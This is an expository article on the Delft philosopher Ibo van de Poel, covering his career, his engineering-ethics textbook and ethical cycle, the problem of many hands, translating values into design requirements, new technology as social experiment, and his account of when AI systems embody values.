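# Ibo van de Poel: career and work in the ethics of technology

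## Who is Ibo van de Poel, and how did his career develop?

Ibo van de Poel (born 1966) is a Dutch philosopher of technology. He has worked at Delft University of Technology (TU Delft) since the late 1990s and is a professor of ethics and technology there. He writes mostly about values, such as safety, privacy and fairness, which are things that are good or desirable and can serve as standards for judging a technology.

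Much of this work belongs to Design for Values, which van de Poel (2024), in *Design for values*, describes as an approach for building moral values into a new technology while people are still designing it. It is closely related to the older Value Sensitive Design, which began in the design of computer systems. The technologies are often sociotechnical systems, which need technical artifacts, people and social rules to work. An electricity grid, for example, needs operators, customers and rules about who may connect, as well as cables.

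Philosophers know van de Poel for his work on responsibility in groups, and designers know him for his attempt to say when a product actually embodies a value and is not just advertised as having it. *The Value-Sensitive Conversational Agent Co-Design Framework* (2023), a method for developing chatbots together with their future users, follows his advice to concentrate on "embodied values", which it describes as those that show up in a team's prototypes and other intermediate products. AI researchers mostly cite his 2020 paper, which extends to AI systems an account of value in technology that he had developed with his Delft colleague Peter Kroes. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (2024) agrees with him that technology is not morally neutral. Unlike his argument, it bases its case on the ability of AI systems to make decisions, and it presents the result as a "continuation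 and deepening" of his work.

### Twente

Van de Poel studied philosophy of science, technology and society at the University of Twente from 1985 to 1991, according to the curriculum vitae at the end of *Professor of Excellence is a philosopher in a science world*, a 2024 interview in TU Delft's news magazine, Delta. He also passed the propaedeutic examination in mechanical engineering, which concludes the first year of a Dutch degree. In the interview, he says that he was always good at mathematics and physics, and that this is why analytical philosophy, with its formal and precise reasoning, suits him. But he doesn't think formal reasoning can describe everything, and he disagrees with some of his fellow philosophers about this.

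Van de Poel worked on his doctorate in science and technology studies from 1992 to 1998. The field examines how scientific knowledge and technology come about through the work of people and institutions. His supervisor was Arie Rip, a professor of philosophy of science and technology at Twente (4TU, *Arie Rip*). Rip's centre worked on constructive technology assessment, which involves studying the likely social effects of a technology early enough for the findings to change its development.

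The dissertation dealt with the dynamics of technological development. *Dynamics of Innovation* lists it among historical and sociological studies of how technological regimes emerge, stabilise and change. A regime is roughly the set of shared rules that guides engineers in a field, including their sense of what to try and what to avoid. In *Understanding technical development*, van de Poel and Franssen introduce the concept as one of several that scholars have devised because technical development so often builds on itself and falls into patterns. He returned to the subject as sole author in *The transformation of technological regimes* (van de Poel, 2003), which found readers well outside ethics. When Geels and Schot (2007) listed the names under which research on large technological transitions had grown, they put his "regime transformation" first.

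So he had spent six years studying how technologies change before he took a post studying how they ought to be. His later interest in changing values may come from the same curiosity, but that is my guess from the similarity of the subjects. He does not make the connection himself in the interview.

### Delft

The sources disagree about when he arrived. The curriculum vitae in Delta lists him as assistant professor of ethics and technology from 1997, but he gives the year as 1998 in the accompanying interview, as does TU Delft's *Ibo van de Poel*. He received his doctorate in 1998, so he may have taken the job before finishing his dissertation. He became associate professor in 2007 and full professor in 2012.

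Peter Kroes was his boss when he joined. Van de Poel recalls that the university had a handful of philosophers then, compared with dozens now. In 2024, Delta asked him to choose between Rip and Kroes. He said he had learned a great deal from Rip about his subject and about how to think, but that Kroes was probably the more important example. He had come to Delft still "searching for who I was", and Kroes influenced him as much through the kind of person he was as through his philosophy.

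Teaching engineers was a good part of van de Poel's job. According to 4TU's *Ibo van de Poel*, he lectured on ethics and technology in several engineering programmes from 1997 and helped develop AGORA, a web-based program for teaching ethics, and the first Dutch textbook on the subject. He has now taught ethics in every faculty of the university. He told Delta that the English textbook he wrote with Lambèr Royakkers is known as "Ibo's book" in Delft and perhaps as "Lambèr's book" in Eindhoven.

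Many biographies call him Antoni van Leeuwenhoek Professor, a title named after the seventeenth-century Delft microscopist that marks a particular route to a full professorship. Visser explained the route in a blog post, *Antoni van Leeuwenhoek* (2013), when he received such a chair in computer science at Delft. An associate professor in the Netherlands does not normally become a full professor on merit alone, because a chair has to fall vacant or the university has to create one. The Van Leeuwenhoek procedure lets Delft promote one of its own associate professors without a vacancy or outside recruitment. It is also meant to give the new professor several years of teaching and research without having to run a research team. TU Delft describes the chairs as a way to promote outstanding young researchers (*Gary Steele and Leo DiCarlo appointed as AvL-professors*, 2018).

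Van de Poel most likely received the title in 2012, when he became a full professor, since the scheme exists to make that promotion possible. His undated 4TU profile, written before the publication of a handbook he was co-editing on Design for Values, already includes it. TU Delft's profile also includes it, so the university was still using the title after he gained the academy membership listed there, in 2020. Two other biographies leave it out. Delta's 2024 list of his posts has only "full professor", and the note on him for a 2023 book from Open Book Publishers has "Professor in Ethics and Technology". Neither gives an end date for the title, so it is unclear whether he still holds it, but "professor of ethics and technology" is correct either way.

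### Two institutes and two directors

Van de Poel's name often appears beside that of Jeroen van den Hoven, another Delft professor of ethics and technology, and their leadership roles are easy to confuse.

The older of the two institutions that van de Poel and van den Hoven shared is the 3TU Centre for Ethics and Technology, which joined the ethicists of the technical universities in Delft, Eindhoven and Twente. It became the 4TU Centre when Wageningen entered the federation. Some of its research is for outside clients. 4TU lists a study for the Dutch Ministry of the Interior, from 2004 to 2006, on accountability in the systems an electronic government uses to identify its citizens, and another project on the design of hospital archives for medical images. Van de Poel was the centre's managing director from 2006 to 2009. Van den Hoven was its founding scientific director, from 2007 to 2013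 according to WHO's *Professor Jeroen van den Hoven*.

The Delft Design for Values Institute belongs to TU Delft alone. Five of the university's eight faculties, ranging from architecture to computer science, founded it, according to the institute's *People organisation* page. Van de Poel succeeded van den Hoven as its scientific director in 2023, a change the Delft Design for Values Institute (2022) announced that December. Van den Hoven now directs a separate body, the Delft Digital Ethics Centre.

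The Delft Design for Values Institute's task follows from how scattered the field is. People who design for sustainability have their own tools, such as life-cycle analysis, which may be of no use to someone designing for responsibility. In military technology, some of the people involved may be working to defeat the value that the designers want to serve. The institute's *What is Design for Values?* gives both examples and argues that the different groups still share enough problems to benefit from talking to each other. One shared problem is turning a word like "fairness" into a requirement that a designer can act on, and then checking whether the finished design meets it. Another is that stakeholders can want things they should not get, so the institute examines whether the values people bring to a project are morally acceptable, rather than simply collecting them.

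### Grants

From 2005 to 2007, Van de Poel had a project funded by NWO, the Dutch research council, that studied ethical issues alongside an ongoing research and development project. He then led a second NWO project, from 2007 to 2012, on the problem of many hands, in which a group seems responsible for an outcome but no individual member can be held responsible for it. From 2009 to 2011 he also had a European project on the ethics of synthetic biology. He spent the academic year 2010–2011 at the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, working on a book about values in engineering design.

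In 2010 NWO awarded him a VICI grant, its large personal grant for established researchers, to study new technologies as social experiments. (TU Delft and the World Economic Forum's *Ibo Van de Poel* both give 2010, though 2011 appears elsewhere.) He later led PRISMA, a European project on responsible innovation in industry. In April 2018 he received his largest personal award, an Advanced Grant of 2.5 million euros from the European Research Council, to study how values change (TU Delft, *Ibo van de Poel in TU Delta over ERC grant*, 2018).

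He is also one of six principal investigators of Ethics of Socially Disruptive Technologies, a Dutch programme that involves several universities and runs from 2020 to the end of 2029. Its researchers study technologies that disrupt institutions, practices and beliefs, and sometimes the concepts people think with. For example, the mechanical ventilator could keep a body breathing after the brain had stopped working, so doctors and lawyers had to reconsider what "dead" meant. Van de Poel's recent writing reflects this interest in concepts. The newest items in TU Delft's *I.R. van de Poel*, the university's list of his publications, include an article on conceptual engineering, the deliberate assessment and repair of concepts, in which he argues that some concepts are less open to it than others. The newest items also include studies of AI in education and of training in AI ethics for public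 servants.

### Honours, integrity work and his own view

The Royal Netherlands Academy of Arts and Sciences (KNAW) elected him in 2020. He was one of eighteen new members and one of four from Delft, according to TU Delft's *Frans van der Helm appointed as KNAW member*.

Since 2021 he has also been an integrity officer of the university. Some of that work is moral deliberation, where his training helps, but much of it is more practical, such as designing a complaints procedure or working out how legal requirements and moral concerns fit together. The role began as half a day a week, but by the time of the 2024 interview it took two to three days, on top of his work for the institute and his professorship. He attributed the increase to "all the events of the last six months or so". Asked whether he was an academic or an integrity officer first, he said an academic, and called the choice egocentric.

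The interview marked the Professor of Excellence Award (*Leermeesterprijs*), which he received on 2 September 2024. The Delft University Fund created the prize in 1994, and it comes with 15,000 euros for a sabbatical, according to TU Delft's *Professors of Excellence*. It goes each year to a Delft professor who excels in both research and teaching, and TU Delft's *Award Ceremony* stresses that nobody can win without the recommendation of colleagues, students and doctoral researchers. He told Delta that it meant more to him personally than the Spinoza Prize, the highest scientific distinction in the Netherlands, would, because it showed that he had "been there for people". He would rather be a good mentor than an intellectual beacon, and he does not mind when the people he supervises move away from his own work.

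Delta's interview consisted of ten either-or questions. Van de Poel warned at the start that his answer would mostly be "both", so it would be unwise to read a worked-out moral theory into his answers. He leans towards virtue ethics, which starts from good character, over deontological ethics, which starts from duties and rules, though he wants rules as well. His reason is that laws and guidelines, which set out the duties, always lag behind what engineers are inventing, so the early stages of a technology depend a good deal on people who are careful and think about what could go wrong.

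Van de Poel singles out the American pragmatist philosopher John Dewey for the idea that values and moral principles are always provisional. People act on them, see whether things get better, and revise them if not. Van de Poel thinks learning by experiment in this way is unusual among ethicists but would seem quite natural to a physicist.

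## What did he and his co-authors contribute to engineering ethics?

Van de Poel's textbook on engineering ethics grew out of mistakes that he and Lambèr Royakkers, an ethicist at Eindhoven, kept seeing in their students' reasoning. Each had taught the subject to large groups of Dutch engineering students for about ten years. Students jumped to conclusions and overlooked facts. Some applied an ethical theory as if it were a formula, and others treated a moral judgment as an opinion that nobody could usefully discuss.

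### The ethical cycle

Van de Poel and Royakkers developed the ethical cycle, a procedure for working through a moral problem in five phases. They published it in *The Ethical Cycle*, a 2007 paper in a business ethics journal, and then built their 2011 textbook, *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering*, around it. In the textbook, they take the underlying idea from the engineering ethicist Caroline Whitbeck, who compares moral problems to design problems. A designer rarely starts with a final statement of the problem or a complete list of options, and several designs may be good enough without any single scale to rank them. Whitbeck complains that philosophers hide this similarity by presenting moral problems as multiple-choice questions.

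The 2007 article applies the cycle to a case from an American textbook. An engineer called David has $50,000 to spend on traffic lights and must recommend one of two crossings. About 24,000 vehicles a day approach the city crossing, where two people die each year. The rural crossing has 6,000 vehicles a day and one death a year. Lights would halve the deaths at either crossing.

The first phase is to state what the moral problem is, who has to act, and what makes the problem moral. Van de Poel and Royakkers define a moral problem as one in which two or more positive values or norms cannot all be fully realised. David has to weigh total safety, which favours the city, against a fair distribution of risk, which seems to favour the countryside. Many of their students saw no moral problem here and chose the city because lights there save more lives.

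The student then analyses the stakeholders, the values and the facts, including uncertain facts. If an important fact is uncertain, they can give a conditional answer, with one option for each way the fact might turn out.

The third phase, finding options, requires some invention. Whitbeck points out that David might be able to put up signs at both crossings. The authors' own example is the barrier in the Oosterschelde, a Dutch estuary. After a flood in 1953 killed more than 1,800 people, the government planned to close off the estuary, but environmentalists and fishermen objected. In 1972 students proposed a barrier that would normally stay open and close only when a flood threatened. The government eventually built one, which cost much more than the original plan would have.

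In the fourth phase the student judges the options using several ethical theories, as well as intuition. A utilitarian, who wants the greatest total benefit, can put a price on the accidents that the lights would prevent. At $52,000 a life, the city lights produce a net gain of $15,400 and the rural lights a net loss of $21,720. At $235,000 a life both produce a gain, but the city's is still far larger. These figures compare one year of prevented accidents with the whole cost of the lights. If the accident rates held, the rural lights would pay for themselves within two years even at the lower price, though the city lights would still produce the larger gain. A test based on fairness favors the rural lights, because a driver approaching the rural crossing runs twice the risk of being killed.

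The last phase, reflection, deals with this disagreement. No sensible set of prices reverses the utilitarian result, but the fairness result is less secure. If the same commuters use the city crossing every day, their yearly risk could be higher than that of rural drivers. Strict equality of risk would also absurdly require society to make its safest driver less safe, even if nobody else gained. One defensible conclusion is that everyone has a right to a minimum level of safety, and that David may choose the city if both crossings already meet it.

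Van de Poel and Royakkers model this phase on wide reflective equilibrium, a method they take from the philosopher Norman Daniels. A person adjusts judgments about the case, moral principles and broader theories until they fit together. Someone who chooses the city on utilitarian grounds but refuses to put a price on human life has to give something up. The authors accept that two careful people may give up different things. They advise anyone who has completed the cycle to treat the result as provisional and discuss it with the people it affects.

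The second edition of *Ethics, Technology, and Engineering* (Van de Poel and Royakkers, 2023) adds Ubuntu and Confucianism to the ethical theories and includes chapters on responsible innovation and Design for Values. The 2011 edition had only a short section on Value Sensitive Design, an older, related approach, among the methods for handling trade-offs.

### The problem of many hands

The ethical cycle is mainly a tool for individual judgment. But engineers usually work in large groups, where each person can act defensibly and the result can still be a disaster. Van de Poel, Royakkers and Sjoerd Zwart examined this problem in *Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* (2015), the main book from the research project on the subject. Tiago de Lima, Neelke Doorn and Jessica Nihlén Fahlquist also contributed chapters.

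Dennis Thompson named the problem of many hands in 1980, when he wrote about how hard it is to say which officials are responsible for a government's decisions. The 2015 book and the textbook define it more strictly, as a case where it is reasonable to hold a group morally responsible but not reasonable to hold any one member responsible. Even with a complete record of who did what, there might be no individual to blame.

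*Moral Responsibility and the Problem of Many Hands* distinguishes five senses of "responsibility", according to a review of the book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. Accountability, blameworthiness and liability concern what has already happened, while obligation and virtue concern the future. These distinctions can be useful in cases such as Volkswagen's cheating on emissions tests. When the cheating came to light in 2015, the company's chief executive resigned and accepted responsibility but denied wrongdoing, as Quartz recounts in an interview with van de Poel, *When a company does something wrong, how should we decide who to blame?* In the book's terms, the chief executive could be accountable without being blameworthy.

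Van de Poel and Royakkers set four conditions for blaming someone. The person must have done something wrong, the wrongdoing must have helped cause the outcome, the person must have been able to know about it, and the person must have acted freely.

Their example is the Citicorp headquarters in New York, a 59-storey tower completed in 1977. Because the plans included a church beneath the tower, the structural engineer, William LeMessurier, placed its four pillars between the corners instead of at them. During construction the contractor replaced welded joints with bolted ones, and an employee of LeMessurier's firm approved the change without telling him. Neither the position of the pillars nor the bolts were dangerous alone, but together they left the tower so weak against diagonal winds that a storm of a kind expected every sixteen years could have destroyed it. LeMessurier discovered this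 in 1978. In the textbook, they ask who was to blame in 1977, before anyone knew of the danger.

All three acted freely and contributed to the weakness, so whether they are to blame depends on what they knew and whether they did anything wrong. LeMessurier did not know about the bolts. The contractor did, but lacked the expertise to see the danger and had asked for approval. The employee who gave approval had reason to think that bolts were sound, and probably understood the design less well than LeMessurier. Even LeMessurier needed several weeks to find the weakness after he learned of the change. The textbook therefore excuses each of them.

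The group meets all four conditions, although no individual member does. The three could have discovered the danger if they had pooled what they knew. They also fell short of reasonable care, because such an unusual structure called for a check on diagonal winds. The building code of the time did not require one, but New York's 1899 code had.

The textbook describes other ways this can happen. One driver's exhaust may be harmless while all drivers' exhaust together puts future generations at risk, so the wrongdoing appears only at the group level. In a company, an employee may know about a defect but have no power to fix it, while a manager has the power but could not have known.

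The weakest step in the Citicorp argument is the verdict on the employee. Much of his defence comes from his employer, LeMessurier, who argued that the tower would never have been finished if every decision had waited for his office. And if reasonable care required a check on diagonal winds, it is fair to ask whether that was the designer's duty from the start. Braham and van Hees (2009) raise a similar but more general objection in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, which predates the book. They argue, against Thompson and Philip Pettit, that philosophers are too quick to conclude that no individual is responsible.

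According to the textbook, a group facing such gaps should distribute responsibility fairly, blaming only people who meet the conditions, and effectively, so as to prevent harm. The textbook has, by its own account, no clear-cut way to reconcile these two aims, but it examines how well the law, organisations and technical designs do so. In the 2015 book, Doorn suggests that the people involved should agree on a procedure for dividing responsibilities, even if they hold different moral theories. In the same book, Fahlquist wants institutions to encourage responsibility as a virtue, which means taking on duties voluntarily and with judgment. This requires care, moral imagination and practical wisdom, so professional education would have to develop these alongside technical skill.

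A reviewer in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews doubts that the first proposal will work. Doorn relies on John Rawls's idea of an overlapping consensus, in which people with different outlooks support the same arrangement for their own reasons. The reviewer objects that the overlap may be empty or may not answer the question at hand. People who disagree about what fairness is may well disagree about whether a particular division of duties is fair. The objection seems right about hard cases, but a project team can often agree on who checks the joints without agreeing on a theory of justice.

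There is also a dispute about which groups can be responsible. The book includes groups whose members have no common aim but could reasonably be expected to organise themselves to prevent harm. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that a random collection of people has no responsibility beyond that of its members. If they should have cooperated, each person who failed to try is individually responsible. On that view, a theory of many hands has no further responsibility to explain in such groups.

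Climate change may be the hardest case. According to E-International Relations, an online publication on world politics, a strict analysis of individual responsibility may lead to the conclusion that nobody is responsible for it. The forward-looking senses of responsibility partly address this problem, since people can have a duty to reduce emissions even if nobody in particular is to blame for past emissions.

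### From values to design requirements

One way to prevent harm is to write the relevant values into a product's specification, so that engineers have to deal with them. But a specification needs something more definite than "safety" or "welfare". In a 2013 chapter, "Translating values into design requirements", van de Poel proposed a three-layer hierarchy, with values at the top, norms for what people should do or avoid in the middle, and design requirements at the bottom.

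*Chapter 20 Translating Values into Design Requirements* (2023), a blog's summary of the chapter, explains his example of housing for laying hens. The value is animal welfare. To find out what that means for a hen, people turned to ethology, the study of how animals behave in natural surroundings. This led to norms that hens should have enough living space, a nest to lay in, freedom to scratch and take dust baths, and a perch to rest on. Governments then turned the norms into requirements. The European Union set a minimum space for each hen and made nests and perches compulsory in what it calls enriched cages.

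Reading the hierarchy upwards shows the reason for each requirement. A cage has a perch so that hens can rest on it, and they should be able to rest because their welfare matters. An engineer who can't trace a requirement back to a value has reason to ask why it is there.

In slides that KNVI, the Dutch association of information professionals, has put online, van de Poel separates two tasks. Conceptualisation clarifies what a value means in general, and specification makes it definite enough to guide decisions in a particular setting. Conceptualisation is mostly philosophical, while specification needs people who know the field, such as the ethologists in the case of the hens.

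Each step down the hierarchy requires judgment. Ethology can show that hens scratch and take dust baths, but it cannot settle how much space a hen is owed when more space makes eggs more expensive, or whether a cage with a perch is good enough. Amsterdam Economic Board's *Value hierarchy*, which recommends the method for applying a set of values about city data, retells the example and mentions that hens enjoy walking around. Someone who gave that observation enough weight might reject cages altogether. The hierarchy doesn't settle who is right, but it does show that the two sides share a value and disagree about the norm.

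Van de Poel, Jeroen van den Hoven and Pieter Vermaas edited the *Handbook of Ethics, Values, and Technological Design* (2015), which treats such questions more broadly. Van de Poel's contributions include a chapter with Kroes, *Design for values and the definition, specification, and operationalization of values*, which first appeared online in 2014. There he also discussed conflicts between values, which a separate hierarchy for each value cannot resolve.

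Part of the difficulty is mathematical. Suppose that safety, cost and sustainability each rank three designs in a different order, and a team wants one overall ranking. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no general rule for combining rankings of three or more options can satisfy a short list of reasonable conditions. His theorem was about voters, but van de Poel applies it to design by treating each criterion as a voter. A team can avoid the problem if it has more than rankings to work with, for example if it can measure everything in money. But then somebody must first decide what a life is worth, as in the example of David's traffic lights. Van de Poel compares six methods for handling such conflicts and proposes a combination of them.

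### New technology as a social experiment

All this assumes that designers have some idea of what their product will do to people, but with a really new technology they may not. Van de Poel studied this problem in his VICI project and set out an ethical framework for such cases in a paper published online in 2015 and in a journal's special issue in 2016.

In *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology* (2015), Van de Poel calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience of using it to judge its benefits and risks. Google Glass was experimental in this sense, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is a mixed case because engineers have run reactors for more than fifty years, but that is very little experience for judging the storage of waste that must be kept safely for up to 10,000 years.

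Laboratory tests can show only some of what will happen once a technology becomes part of people's lives. David Collingridge described the resulting dilemma in 1980. While a technology is young, people can still change it but do not know its social effects. By the time they know the effects, it may be too entrenched to change.

Most attempts to escape the dilemma rely on better prediction. Van de Poel includes among them Value Sensitive Design and the constructive technology assessment of his former supervisor, Arie Rip. He thinks prediction is worthwhile but limited, and that it can draw attention to thrilling but improbable scenarios. His example is "grey goo", in which tiny self-copying robots consume everything on the planet. Eric Drexler, who devised the scenario, conceded that it was unlikely and that other concerns about nanotechnology deserved more attention.

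Van de Poel's alternative is to introduce a technology gradually, watch what happens and adjust. He credits the idea to Dewey, Karl Popper and the political scientist Charles Lindblom. He adds that introducing a new technology is an experiment on society, whether or not anyone calls it one. People who run experiments on human beings have to follow ethical rules, so he asked what the rules would be for introducing a technology.

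He began with four principles from medical ethics: avoid harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. Then he went through three codes for research on human subjects (the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki and the American Common Rule) and labelled each article with the principles behind it. The four principles covered almost everything, but two articles also specified who had a certain duty, so he added a label for responsibility. Finally, he grouped similar rules and asked whether each still made sense outside medicine, arriving at sixteen conditions.

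| Principle | Conditions |
|---|---|
| Avoid harm | Try other reasonable ways of learning about the risks first; monitor effects while protecting privacy; be able and willing to adapt or stop; contain risks; scale up slowly; stay flexible and avoid lock-in; do not undermine resilience |
| Do good | Have reason to expect social benefits; divide responsibilities clearly |
| Respect autonomy | Inform the people involved; get approval from democratically legitimate bodies; give people influence over the experiment; let them withdraw |
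| Be just | Exclude vulnerable people, or give them extra protection or particular benefits; share risks and benefits fairly; reverse harm or compensate for it |

Van de Poel kept some rules from medical codes almost unchanged, such as the one about trying other means first, and replaced others. The codes require a favourable balance of benefits and risks, but nobody can calculate that balance when some of the risks are unknown, so he asks only for a reasonable expectation of benefit. The codes also require qualified experimenters. Because companies, engineers, governments and users all take part in experimenting with a new technology, he applies his answer to the problem of many hands and asks instead for a clear division of responsibilities among them.

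He departs most from medicine on informed consent. Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger, who had described engineering as social experimentation in a 1983 textbook, made consent their main principle. Van de Poel has three objections. It may be impossible to find everyone whom a technology could affect. Requiring everyone's consent would give each person a veto, however large the benefit to others. And nobody can fully inform people about unknown risks. Martin and Schinzinger suggest that a representative group could consent on behalf of others, but they leave it unclear whether the group must be unanimous. Requiring unanimity would again give each member a veto, and van de Poel doubts that "consent" is still the right word for a majority decision.

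He replaces individual consent with democratic approval. He acknowledges that a majority may then sacrifice a few people for the common good, which the conditions about influence, withdrawal and justice are meant to prevent. But withdrawal has much the same difficulty as consent. Someone can stop using a sunscreen with nanoparticles, but a person who lives near a nuclear plant can withdraw only by moving away or by having the plant shut down, which would again be a veto. For risks that people share, protection has to come mostly from the other conditions.

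There are doubts about feasibility too. *Editors' Overview*, the introduction to the special issue, reports an argument by Kroes that control loses its standard scientific meaning in a sociotechnical system. Nobody can hold everything in a city steady except the one thing under study, as a chemist can in an experiment. In the same issue, Viola Schiaffonati distinguishes control through anticipation from control exercised after a technology has entered society. Van de Poel's framework depends mainly on the second kind. He says the learning he has in mind is trial and error, so Kroes's point is more an objection to the word "experiment" than to the conditions. It does mean that monitoring may reveal harm without revealing the cause.

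Stopping an experiment may also be harder than the framework suggests. *The Need for Governance by Experimentation*, which applies the approach to biofuels, notes that the word "experiment" implies that society can stop it or that people can withdraw. By Collingridge's reasoning, this becomes less true with every year of investment, which is why the conditions on slow growth and lock-in matter so much.

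Each of Van de Poel's sixteen conditions holds unless a stronger moral reason overrides it, and he expects people to revise the list as they gain experience with it. He wrote it for new technologies in general, and others have since applied it to particular ones. *Assessing the artificially intelligent workplace* uses it to judge AI at work, where an employee who wants to withdraw from the experiment may have to leave the job.

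## When does an AI system embody a value, according to Van de Poel?

Engineers who translate a value into design requirements assume that the finished product can embody that value. The philosopher Joseph Pitt thinks it can't, because values guide choices and a razor or a sea dike makes no choices. In *Can technology embody values?* (2014), Kroes and van de Poel argued that it can, and van de Poel extended their account to AI in 2020.

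### Dikes, knives and pacemakers

According to Kroes and van de Poel, an artifact embodies a value if someone designed it to serve that value and, as a result, it can do so under suitable circumstances. A sea dike embodies safety because it protects people from floods and engineers build it for that purpose. A bread knife can kill, but nobody designed it for killing, so it does not embody that disvalue. A badly designed pacemaker was meant to improve patients' lives, but it does not embody that value because it fails to improve them.

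Van de Poel bases his account on the view that something is valuable if there are good reasons to admire, protect or use it, whether or not anyone does. Those reasons have to come from the thing itself. Someone who promises to guard a box has a reason to protect it, but that reason comes from the promise, so it doesn't show that the box is valuable.

According to Van de Poel, an AI system embodies a value if its designers intended that value and proper use of the system brings it about. The designers' intention is not enough, because the product may not live up to it. The realized value, which is the value that use brings about, is not enough either, because it may depend on luck or misuse. One fatal crash, for example, does not show that a self-driving car is unsafe, since the circumstances may have been exceptional. People also want to judge a system before it goes into service, when there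 are no results yet.

The distinction helps identify what has gone wrong. If the design is sound but people use the product badly, changing how they use it may be enough. If the design does not match the intention, the design has to change. If an AI system discriminates in a way nobody foresaw, the designers may have to add fairness to the values they aim for.

### The parts of an AI system

The 2014 account was about single artifacts. In his 2020 paper, Van de Poel treats AI systems as sociotechnical systems with two kinds of component that traditional ones lack, artificial agents and technical norms.

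| Component | What it is | Can it embody a value? |
|---|---|---|
| Technical artifact | A physical object together with a plan for its use | Yes |
| Institution | A social rule, formal or informal | Yes |
| Human agent | A user, operator or designer | No, but people have values and can embed them in things |
| Artificial agent | A computer system or robot that acts autonomously, interacts with its surroundings and adapts | Yes, but it can lose the value again |
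| Technical norm | A rule in code that governs artificial agents | Yes |

The test for institutions is much the same as for dikes. Dutch drivers must keep to the right or the police will fine them. The rule embodies traffic safety because lawmakers adopted it for that purpose and because traffic is safer when everyone follows it. A rule without a penalty can also embody a value, as the expectation that people greet their neighbours embodies politeness.

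Social rules work through people's expectations of each other. Artificial agents have no such expectations, so van de Poel holds that designers must translate the rules into code. The resulting technical norms work by physical causes alone. Designers can in principle write norms that agents never break, though van de Poel notes that an agent meant to obey the law needs some room for interpretation.

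Van de Poel rejects other philosophers' suggestion that artificial agents could count as moral agents, because he thinks moral agency requires consciousness, free will and intentions. He also has a moral reason for distinguishing people from machines, because anyone who wants AI to respect human autonomy needs a way to tell a person's autonomy from a robot's. On his view, an artificial agent can embody a value but cannot embed one in something else, since it has no intentions of its own.

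### How an agent can lose a value

Unlike a dike, an artificial agent can learn. Learning may help it serve a value in circumstances its designers did not expect. It may also lead the agent to disembody the value, which means adapting so that it no longer serves a value it was designed for.

How likely an AI system is to keep a value depends on what kind of agent it is. Van de Poel borrows a classification of ethical agents from the philosopher James Moor. Implicit ethical agents behave according to values that programmers have built in, without representing those values. Explicit ethical agents represent moral concepts and reason about them. An explicit agent might be better at keeping a value if its designers started from a sound moral theory, but philosophers do not agree on one.

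An explicit agent may instead learn its values from its surroundings. It embodies none at first, because its designers gave it none, and it may learn bad ones. Microsoft's chatbot Tay, which learned from Twitter users, is an example, though not one of van de Poel's. Trolls taught it racist and sexist language, and Microsoft shut it down in less than a day.

Van de Poel suggests that designers either limit an agent's ability to adapt, or monitor the agent and redesign it when necessary. He also warns that relying heavily on explicit ethical agents could weaken people's moral autonomy and responsibility.

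### Whole systems

Most large sociotechnical systems grow out of older ones rather than being designed from scratch, so Van de Poel relaxes his condition for whole systems. A system embodies a value if components designed for that value make the system serve it. To check this, one asks what would happen if the people and artificial agents involved followed the relevant rules.

This standard is fairly permissive. Some components may have nothing to do with the value, and the people who run the system need not care about it personally. Redesigning one component may be enough to make a system embody the value. Van de Poel thinks institutions are often the best place to start, because they hold a system together. In AI systems he would also look at the technical norms, which he thinks researchers neglect in favour of building ethics into the agents. Designers could make some norms unchangeable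 so that the system cannot lose the value as it learns.

This definition depends heavily on the assumption that everyone follows the rules. A hospital's AI tool might be safe only if a doctor checks every result, and the doctors might be too busy to do so. The tool would still embody safety under this definition, even though patients would not be safe. Van de Poel can reply that this is why he separates embodied from realized value, and why he wants people to keep monitoring and redesigning AI systems after release. He calls the need for oversight somewhat paradoxical, since autonomous systems might seem to need less human intervention than older ones.

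### Do the designers' intentions matter?

A hard case for van de Poel's account is a recommender system built to serve customers that also steers them into echo chambers and spreads falsehood. He holds that it does not embody untruth, because nobody designed it for untruth. He admits that this may seem mistaken. But if he dropped the condition about designers' intentions, a bread knife would embody killing. People can misuse almost anything, so artifacts would embody far too many values.

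Van de Poel's solution is that once a bad effect keeps recurring, designers acquire a duty to design for the opposite value, even if they did not intend the effect. Until they do so, the system fails to embody a good value, such as truth.

This seems right for a recommender system's first months but less so for its later years, when the company may know about the falsehoods and leave the system unchanged because it makes money. Van de Poel says that an unintended effect can become embodied when people adopt it as a purpose. He mainly has welcome effects in mind, but a company that comes to rely on the falsehoods might also meet this condition.

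Michael Klenk, who wrote his criticism as part of van de Poel's European research project, proposes an account that does not rely on designers' intentions. He objects first that these intentions are hard to discover. A designer may choose wood because it is cheap, local or pleasant to touch, and nobody can tell which from the finished object. Design documents can help, but a second manufacturer might copy the object exactly with quite different aims, in which case two indistinguishable objects would embody different values.

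Klenk also objects that, on Van de Poel's account, designers seem to fix an artifact's value permanently when they create it, whatever people later do with it. Yet people keep finding new purposes for things, as when they used portable cassette players to listen to religious sermons.

Klenk argues that an artifact's values depend on its affordances, the actions it makes possible for people in given circumstances. An artifact embodies a value if there is reason to welcome or oppose the ability it gives them. An AK-47 makes killing easy, so on this account it is bad whatever its designer intended. Klenk acknowledges that the account may give artifacts too many values, since even a spoon can be used to kill. He therefore considers what normal users could do in normal circumstances, though he doubts that anyone can define "normal" without making value judgments. This restriction rules out the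 spoon, but normal users could still kill quite easily with a bread knife.

Van de Poel has a reasonable answer to much of the criticism. He counts the plan for using an artifact as part of the artifact, so he accepts that two physically identical objects can embody different values. Users who develop a new use and pass it on to others have in effect redesigned the artifact, even if its physical structure stays the same. A use plan is also easier to discover than a private intention, because designers have to communicate it to users, though it doesn't fully record what they were trying to achieve.

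In *Artifacts and affordances*, Tollon (2021) sides with Klenk against accounts based on designed properties, but pays more attention to the user's concerns. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* leaves the dispute open. It treats a designer's intention as additional evidence that a system is not neutral, but does not decide whether the intention is necessary.

### Can anyone insert a value into AI?

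Other critics reject the idea that values can be embedded in technology. They argue that society and technology shape each other, and that values are what people consider important and then attribute to a system because of its effects. One of their examples is a gender-neutral online advertisement for science and engineering jobs, which fewer women than men saw because other advertisers were paying more to reach young women. The critics conclude that the bias arose from an auction, the advertisers' budgets and ideas about what women buy, rather than from the code.

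Much of this is compatible with van de Poel's view. He also treats AI as a sociotechnical system, and he could describe the advertisement as a realized disvalue that nobody had designed into the system. Part of the disagreement is about the word "value", since he thinks people can be wrong about what is valuable.

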